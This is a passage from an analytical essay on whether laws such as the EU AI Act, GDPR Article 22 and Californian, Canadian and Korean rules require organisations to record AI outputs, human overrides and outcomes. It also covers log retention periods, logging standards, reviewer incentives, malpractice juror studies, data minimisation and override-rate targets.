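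A provider could fix this through its instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to use the system as instructed. If a provider wrote "store the score, the decision and the reason for any override" into its manual, a voluntary practice could become close to a legal duty for its customers. Few providers have an obvious commercial reason to do this, since customers could use the records to see how often their own staff improve on the product.

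### Article 72: monitoring after sale

Of these articles, only Article 72 could lead providers to record the outcomes of cases. It requires providers to collect and analyse relevant data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check whether the systems still comply with the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. A provider that declared its model 92% accurate can hardly check that figure without learning how some of the cases turned out.

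But the provider chooses which data are relevant. The data "may be provided by deployers", wording that doesn't require deployers to hand over outcomes. The Act also defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose. A provider can measure this for the AI alone by comparing its outputs with outcomes, without looking at the final decisions. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, and some police overrides are among the hardest to study.

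The 2026 amendment weakened this article somewhat. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of what each plan had to include, by February 2026. The Commission now has to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. It can use that guidance to recommend that plans cover overrides and outcomes, but not to require it, as it could have with a binding list.

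The table shows what each article explicitly requires someone to record.

| | AI output | Final decision | Reviewer | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, most systems | Only if "relevant" | No | No | No | No |
| Article 12, remote biometric identification | Inputs that led to a match | No | Yes | No | No |
| Article 14 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Articles 19 and 26 | If the log has it | If the log has it | If the log has it | If the log has it | No |
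| Article 72 | Only if "relevant" | Only if "relevant" | No | No | Only if "relevant" |

No article requires an organisation to store all five together.

### Does the Act imply a full record anyway?

The argument that it does starts from the Act's purposes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces Recital 71, which states that information on how systems perform throughout their lifetime is essential for tracing them, checking compliance and monitoring them. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a log that omits the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision cannot show whether reviewers resist automation bias. Article 86 also gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role, which is difficult to give if nobody kept the output.

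*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, includes the example of a doctor who overrides a confident AI recommendation. The question is whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the doctor saw, which model version produced it and whether the doctor could still have changed the decision. One contributor, Royce Priem, argued that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision and are lost unless they are recorded then. He thinks Article 14 forces organisations to capture them "without saying so". These are private opinions, but the practical point about recording is correct.

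The Commission's draft guidelines give this reading some support. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the drafts explain that adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output. The most convincing evidence that reviewers can overturn outputs is that they sometimes do, but a handful of documented overrides would prove that without a full record.

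The case against rests on what the lawmakers wrote elsewhere. They listed fields for remote biometric identification, so they could have done the same for other systems and chose not to. EU banking rules explicitly require banks to document overrides of credit grades and analyse how those loans performed, so lawmakers had a model to copy if they wanted the same for hiring tools or benefit decisions. The Act also has a separate article on record-keeping, so an article about design would be an odd place for a detailed record-keeping duty.

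*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) takes a middle position that seems right. It argues that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 but can still fail as evidence that oversight was effective in a particular case. It adds that a well-structured record can support a claim of effective oversight, but keeping one doesn't fulfill the oversight duty.

The narrow view therefore fits the text better. A deployer can probably comply with the letter of the Act while keeping too few records to find out whether its reviewers help. But a regulator or court may later interpret "effectively overseen" more strictly, and an organisation that had kept only error logs would then be unable to show that its earlier oversight was effective. That risk is a stronger legal reason to keep a full record than any single article of the Act.

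### Six months is shorter than most outcomes take

The minimum retention period would be too short for many of the studies described so far. The table compares it with the time researchers allowed for outcomes to appear.

| Outcome | Time allowed | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosis in the German screening study PRAIM | At least 200 days | About 2 weeks |
| Mortgage at least 60 days overdue, in the Federal Reserve economists' study | Up to 1 year | Up to 6 months |
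| Rearrest of people on US federal probation | 2 years | 18 months |
| Cancer found later, in the British study of old mammograms | 39 months | 33 months |

A hospital that deletes its AI logs after six months can lose the evidence of a harmful override. Suppose an AI marks a woman's mammogram as suspicious, the radiologist clears it, and she finds a lump 14 months later. The hospital would still have the radiologist's report, because hospitals usually keep medical records for years, but it would no longer have the AI's warning. Her cancer would look like one that nobody could have seen.

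The same thing happens with loans and prison files. The final decision goes into a case file that the organisation has other reasons to keep, while the AI output goes into a technical log with its own deletion date. If outcomes took two years to appear and the log was deleted after six months, an analyst would never have both the output and the outcome for any case. An organisation can avoid this by copying the AI output into the case file on the day of the decision.

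The Act requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", with a minimum of six months. A regulator could reasonably argue that logs from a model built to predict default over two years should be kept for at least two years, since nobody can check its predictions sooner. But the Act doesn't mention outcomes when it sets the period, and data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, so a cautious compliance officer might keep the logs for little more than six months.

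Article 18 of the Act, by contrast, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in 2035 could read how a 2028 model was designed and tested, but might find no record of its recommendations. The investigator might also be unable to recompute them, because the documentation may not include a working copy of the model.

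Banks and other institutions that EU financial services law already subjects to governance requirements must keep the logs as part of the documents they hold under that law. Financial rules therefore set the retention period, which is usually several years. This makes consumer lending one of the few areas where the AI output is likely to be kept until the outcome is known, in this case whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The Act also treats these firms as having met the deployer's monitoring duty if they comply with financial rules on internal governance, so it doesn't require a bank to start reviewing overrides if its governance doesn't already include such a review.

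### What the logging standards add

Technical standards could specify the fields that Article 12 leaves out. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows a European standard can be presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and had its reference published in the EU's Official Journal.

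Two documents deal directly with AI system logging: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one links it to the Act's requirements.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | Final draft |
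| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Submitted for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft dated September 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and applicable since 14 October 2026 |

The dates of the oversight draft and the quality-management standard come from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 is the only one of the four that already has legal effect under the Act, but it is the least likely to determine what goes into a log because it covers how a provider runs its organisation.

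The standards are late, which is one of the reasons the EU gave for amending the Act, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. If the logging standard appears on schedule in May 2027, providers of systems for the listed uses will have about six months to apply it.

**The international draft allows override records without clearly requiring them.** The 2025 version, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, states that logs "can include" inputs, outputs and decisions. It gives a "user override event" as an example of a log entry and lists three triggers for logging: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. This is more than Article 12 offers. But "can" in a standard marks a possibility, whereas requirements use "shall", and providers choose which events to log based on their assessment of risk.

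The fields that the draft does require seem meant for diagnosing software failures. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, severity levels, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. If the software runs normally but the model gives a good borrower a bad score, there is no error code to log, even though human review is supposed to catch such cases.

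The European draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, is also mainly about the system. In it, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could do this without showing whether the reviewer agreed with any given output. The contents page lists a clause on the people involved in review, but only for remote biometric identification. The draft is also written primarily for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, while those who use the systems usually make the final decisions.

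But under one of its provisions, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, providers would have to ensure that logs last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. For a missed cancer, that could mean keeping the AI's reading for years instead of six months. A hospital can't know in advance which women will turn out to have cancer, so it would have to keep the logs for all of them, which would help with ordinary outcomes too. It is much less clear whether a wrongly refused loan counts as irreversible harm.

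There may be little time to improve the draft standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional rule under which a draft can skip its final vote if the consultation goes well, with comments from the consultation deferred to the next version. If a hospital or researcher asked for override fields in 2026, those fields might therefore be missing from the edition that providers use when the duties begin.

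### Rules that turn on meaningful review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. The restriction does not apply when a firm's staff genuinely review each decision, so the firm may have to prove that they do.

Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that a human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough. They also advise organisations to record how far people are involved and at what stage. One paragraph describing the process in an impact assessment could satisfy that advice. The UK data protection regulator's audit toolkit is more specific and recommends logging each override and the reason for it.

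A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it more important to keep records of AI output. The case concerned credit scores sold by the German agency SCHUFA, and the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. A lender that wants to show it doesn't draw strongly on the score needs records of both the scores and its decisions, so it can work out how often they differ and for what kinds of applicant. But the Dane County trial showed that people can agree with a score most of the time without being much influenced by it, so a high agreement rate would be weaker evidence against the lender than it looks.

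California's privacy regulations on automated decisions use a similar test. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions such as lending and hiring. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The analysis is the hardest of these conditions to prove afterwards, because a signature shows only that someone approved the result. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

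**California's employment rules come closest to requiring a record of AI outputs before human override.** Since 1 October 2025, employers have had to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years, including the system's inputs and outputs and data on employment decisions. An employer that uses software to rank applicants should still have the rankings and the hiring decisions four years later. By then it may also know how well the people it hired have performed, but it won't know how the rejected applicants would have performed. The rules don't require employers to record why they departed from a ranking or what the recruiter saw. They also apply only to data that exist, so recruiters who don't write down their first impressions don't have to start.

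Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make or assist administrative decisions, and requires a person to make the final decision when the potential impact is high. Departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using a system. It includes questions on whether staff can override the system, whether the department will log overrides, and whether an audit trail will show which version of the system supported each decision.

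These are almost the right questions, and the government publishes the completed questionnaires, so outsiders can see which departments answered yes. But the main consequence of answering no is that the department loses points in a score that helps determine the system's impact level. And a department can answer yes even if it logs only overrides and not the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system.

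South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to arrange human supervision and to document the measures they took to make the system safe and reliable. Like much of the EU Act, this provides evidence that a safeguard exists. An inspector could confirm that a Korean lender had appointed a supervisor and written a procedure, but still have no records of individual cases to check whether the supervisor was right.

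| Rule | Fields required | Retention | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | "Relevant" events, with no list of fields | At least 6 months; financial firms follow financial rules | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Time of use, database, inputs that led to a match, people who verified it | At least 6 months | 2 December 2027 |
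| GDPR, Article 22 | None listed | No longer than necessary | May 2018 |
| California privacy regulations | None listed for individual outputs | None set for outputs | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| California employment regulations | Data that go into and come out of the system, and data on employment decisions | 4 years | 1 October 2025 |
| Canada's Directive | None listed for each case; the questionnaire covers override logs and audit trails | Follows government record-keeping rules | April 2019 |
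| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Documents on safety measures | None set in the Act itself | 22 January 2026 |

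## What does keeping the record cost, and how does it change reviewers?

Most of these laws let the organisation decide whether to keep a full record, so the cost matters. Storage is cheap. If the ten fields take up 5 kilobytes per case, a lender's 50,000 loans need 250 megabytes. Staff time costs more. A lender that investigates 198 of a month's agreements, at an hour per file, needs one person for about five weeks. The harder objections concern the people whose decisions and data are in the record.

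### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that suggests what enforcement staff should do next. It applies fixed rules to case data and produces a prioritised list, and a caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* describes two features that favour acceptance. Caseworkers have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

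If explaining an override takes two minutes, a caseworker who doubts 15 recommendations a day can save half an hour by accepting them all. The log would then show 15 agreements because the rule meant to document disagreement had discouraged it.

The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) includes the Home Office's defence. The Home Office says that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It also says that accepting a recommendation has no effect by itself, because the caseworker still has to enter the action in another system. This weakens Privacy International's argument a little, since accepting involves extra work too. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents, and it didn't test how carefully caseworkers review recommendations.

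Privacy International's evidence has a similar gap. It shows how the Home Office designed the tool, but not how often caseworkers accept a recommendation they doubt. The ministry checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, but this seems to test the rules more than the caseworkers.

One remedy is to ask reviewers for reasons when they agree as well. At a minute each, the lender with 3,960 agreements a month would spend 66 hours explaining all of them, or a little over three hours explaining a random one in twenty. But with sampling, accepting is still easier than rejecting. If one acceptance in five requires a two-minute reason, accepting takes 24 seconds on average, while rejecting still takes two minutes. The organisation should therefore also make rejections quicker to explain, for example with a short list of reasons and an optional note.

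The software should lock the reviewer's choice before it asks for a reason, or some reviewers will see the form and switch to agreeing with the AI, which doesn't require one. If an organisation can't lock the choice, it can at least log each time a reviewer starts to reject, sees the form and goes back. That count directly measures how often the form deters reviewers from rejecting. A log that keeps only the latest choice would record these cases as ordinary agreements.

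A randomised test can separate the deterrent from a more welcome effect, which is that writing a reason makes people think. Suppose a benefits office assigns cases at random to three screens:

| Screen | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Asks for a reason only after an override | 6% |
| Asks for a reason either way | 9% |
| Never asks for a reason | 9% |

Here the one-sided rule probably suppressed a third of the overrides. If the screen with no prompt had also produced 6%, the extra overrides on the second screen would more likely have come from closer reading.

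### What the record does in court

A stored AI warning that a doctor dismissed is useful evidence for a patient who sues. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on this by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors heard about AI.

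| What the mock jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The same mistake looked much worse when the AI had caught it. A doctor who knows this may call a scan abnormal mainly because the AI did, which leads to unnecessary tests and makes the log a less reliable record of what the doctor thought.

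The record can also help the doctor if the AI missed the bleed too. If the figures are right, keeping the output raises a radiologist's average risk only if the AI had found more than about a quarter of the bleeds that end up in court. That threshold is very rough, because the 6-point difference between hearing nothing about AI and hearing that it missed the bleed could be due to chance. If it is, the record brings the doctor no benefit to offset the harm. Deleting the output also isn't the same as never having used AI, because jurors who learn that a hospital deleted it may assume the worst. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages may not apply to actual trials.

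Telling people the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. A hospital can calculate that rate for its own cases only if it has kept the AI's outputs and found out which were wrong, so records that can be used against a doctor can also provide evidence for the defence.

A follow-up study gives hospitals a stronger reason to store the doctor's first reading. Nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had called a brain scan normal although the AI had flagged it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 53% did when the radiologist had read it both before and after. To benefit in a real case, the hospital would have to prove that the first reading took place, which it can do with a timestamped human-first record.

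*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse an expert who didn't. An AI's box around the abnormality points it out in advance. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep such marks permanently on the images. It also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

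**Following the AI may protect a doctor even when the advice is unusual.** Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table below groups their ratings by the dose the patient received.

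| | Standard dose given | Non-standard dose given |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the AI | 5.45 | 5.16 |
| Doctor rejected the AI | 5.03 | 4.74 |

Following the AI added 0.42 points for either dose. The 248 German doctors in the study, who stood in for court-appointed experts, clearly favoured following the AI only when the patient got the non-standard dose, while the 1,358 other German adults clearly favoured it only for the standard dose. The effects are modest, but none of the groups rewarded doctors for disagreeing with the AI, so a doctor who wants to avoid trouble has a reason to agree with it.

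None of this justifies deleting the output. If an AI flagged a woman's cancer and the radiologist dismissed the warning, she has an interest in finding that out, and she can't if the hospital has erased it. Similarly, if an AI draft of a police report said that a defendant dropped the knife and the officer changed this to "held the knife", the defendant's lawyer needs both versions. The officer may well have been right, in which case the recording should confirm it.

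Keeping the record exposes the organisation to legal risk, but much of that risk comes from letting people see the mistakes that harmed them. A legislature worried about defensive medicine could limit how lawyers use AI outputs in court, or require that jurors also hear the AI's error rates. Either would be better than letting hospitals avoid the risk by keeping no record.

### Personal data and the monitoring of staff

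Privacy International wants the Home Office to review cases more carefully and to store less data about the people in them. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* summarises the group's August 2025 complaint about IPIC and a second tool, which helps decide how long people on immigration bail have to wear a GPS tag. The group objects that the Home Office may keep some IPIC data for at least five years after deleting the rest, and that there appears to be no limit on how long it can keep data from the tagging tool. But the Home Office has to keep old recommendations if anyone is to check whether caseworkers rubber-stamped them.

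Under the minimisation principle in data protection law, an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. To measure human review, a lender needs the AI output, the decision and the outcome for every loan, but it can keep applicants' full financial histories for only the overrides and a random tenth of the agreements. If underwriters override 1% of 50,000 outputs, the lender keeps 5,450 histories instead of 50,000. It can still produce estimates for the whole set by reweighting the sampled agreements. It also doesn't need to record screens or keystrokes, because the times at which a file opened and closed are enough.

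The lender can also keep the research copy separate from the working files and replace names, application numbers and staff identities in it with random codes. Someone outside the lending department holds the list that links codes to people, so analysts can compare reviewers without knowing who they are. The lender can destroy the list once outcomes have been matched to cases. Some people may still be identifiable from the copy, such as an applicant in a small town with unusual assets, so the lender should limit access to it and remove free-text reasons that analysts don't need.

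Reviewers have their own reasons to object, since the record shows how long each of them took and how often each was wrong. Their objection is strongest when a manager ranks them on only a few cases.

Suppose an underwriter made 20 overrides last year and 12 proved corrective, or 60%. The standard error of that share is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11

so the underwriter's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 82%, two standard errors either way. That range includes the 50% break-even point, so twenty cases can't show whether this person helps. To tell a true rate of 60% from 50%, the lender would need nearly 100 overrides, or about five years of them.

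Suppose the lender has 30 equally good underwriters, each with a true rate of 60% and 20 overrides. By chance alone, about four will score below 50% and look harmful, and about four will score 75% or more and look excellent. A manager who retrains the first four and promotes the second four would be acting on noise. But the 30 underwriters made 600 overrides together, so the standard error for the group is only 2 percentage points, and the lender can be confident that its review process works even though it knows very little about any individual underwriter.

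A lender that has to estimate individual rates, as European banks must when they analyse each person's overrides, should adjust each score towards the group's average. Suppose true rates vary between underwriters with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance is then 0.0025 from real differences and 0.012 from chance, so only 0.0025 / 0.0145, or 17%, of any difference from the average is likely to be real. An underwriter who scored 80% in an office that averages 60% therefore has an estimated true rate of about 63%.

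Individual records are still useful for feedback, which needs less certainty than a ranking. To keep reviewers alert, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the kind of instant personal feedback that airport screeners get on planted weapons. Some misconduct can also be detected without statistics. If somebody closes files too fast to have read them, a manager should be able to ask for the name behind the code. Staff will accept this more easily if the organisation has told them in advance which patterns would prompt such a request.

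### Targets for override rates

A manager who worries about rubber-stamping might tell reviewers to override at least 5% of outputs. Reviewers can meet this target most easily by overriding some borderline cases they would otherwise have left alone.

| Per 1,000 cases | Overrides | Corrective | Harmful | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the reviewers believe in | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 fewer |
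| Overrides added to reach 5% | 30 | 9 | 21 | 12 more |
| Total | 50 | 24 | 26 | 2 more |

In this invented example, the target makes a useful review process do slightly worse than the AI alone, while the dashboard shows a healthy 5%. The minimum-change rule for AI-drafted police reports encourages the same behaviour. A maximum also does harm, because a reviewer who has reached it has to let the next error through.

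Setting a target for the share of overrides that are corrective is no safer. A reviewer who makes 40 overrides, 30 of them corrective, prevents a net 20 errors and scores 75%. One who overrides only the five most blatant mistakes prevents five errors but scores 100%. The net number of errors prevented is harder to game, though it depends on how many errors the AI made in each reviewer's cases.

For this reason, the Home Office is sensible not to set targets for rejections. But targets for completed cases can have a similar effect, because a caseworker who is behind will choose the quickest option. Privacy International cites heavy targets and backlogs in immigration casework as a reason to expect rubber-stamping.

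Organisations, like individuals, can game the figures. Where stricter rules apply to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, a firm has a motive to produce a few overrides as proof of involvement. The regulator's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) explains that since 5 February 2026 British law has replaced a general ban on fully automated significant decisions with a more permissive system with safeguards. This change may have weakened the motive to produce overrides, because a firm that can automate openly has less reason to pay someone to click "accept".

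External checks make gaming harder. An auditor can choose the sample after the reviewers have finished, so nobody knows in advance which files to improve. The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how far operators depend on a system's outputs. It also describes a proposal by the researcher Laux to limit auditors' terms or rotate auditors, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they check.

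### Should an agency have to prove that review works first?

Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and found little support for their assumptions. He argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it. Under most current policies, an agency can start using a tool as soon as it has assigned a person to oversee it, and critics have to prove afterwards that the person isn't catching the errors. They usually can't, because the agency holds the data or never collected them.

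One answer to Green is that people value human review for reasons besides accuracy. A refused applicant may want to explain herself to someone who can listen. That is a good reason to keep a human involved, but an agency that relies on it should say so and shouldn't also present the reviewer as a safeguard against a faulty algorithm.

A more serious difficulty is that the proof Green asks for mostly comes from using the tool. An experiment elsewhere can't settle whether a particular office's staff will catch a particular tool's errors, and a small office may never have enough cases for a convincing trial of its own. While an office waits for proof, it keeps deciding the old way, which nobody ever had to prove works. Some of New York's bail judges made systematic mistakes when deciding without an algorithm. If a tool would help, requiring proof first also harms the people affected by such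 mistakes in the meantime.

This is a strong argument against requiring final proof before any use, but it doesn't justify adopting a tool everywhere and hoping the reviewers cope. An agency can run the tool silently for a few months, then give it to a randomly chosen group of staff, with planted errors and a full record from the first day. Before starting, it can publish which results would lead it to expand, change or stop the trial. Small offices can pool their cases if they use the same tool in similar ways. Green's demand would then apply when a trial becomes routine, which is also when a failure starts to affect the most people.
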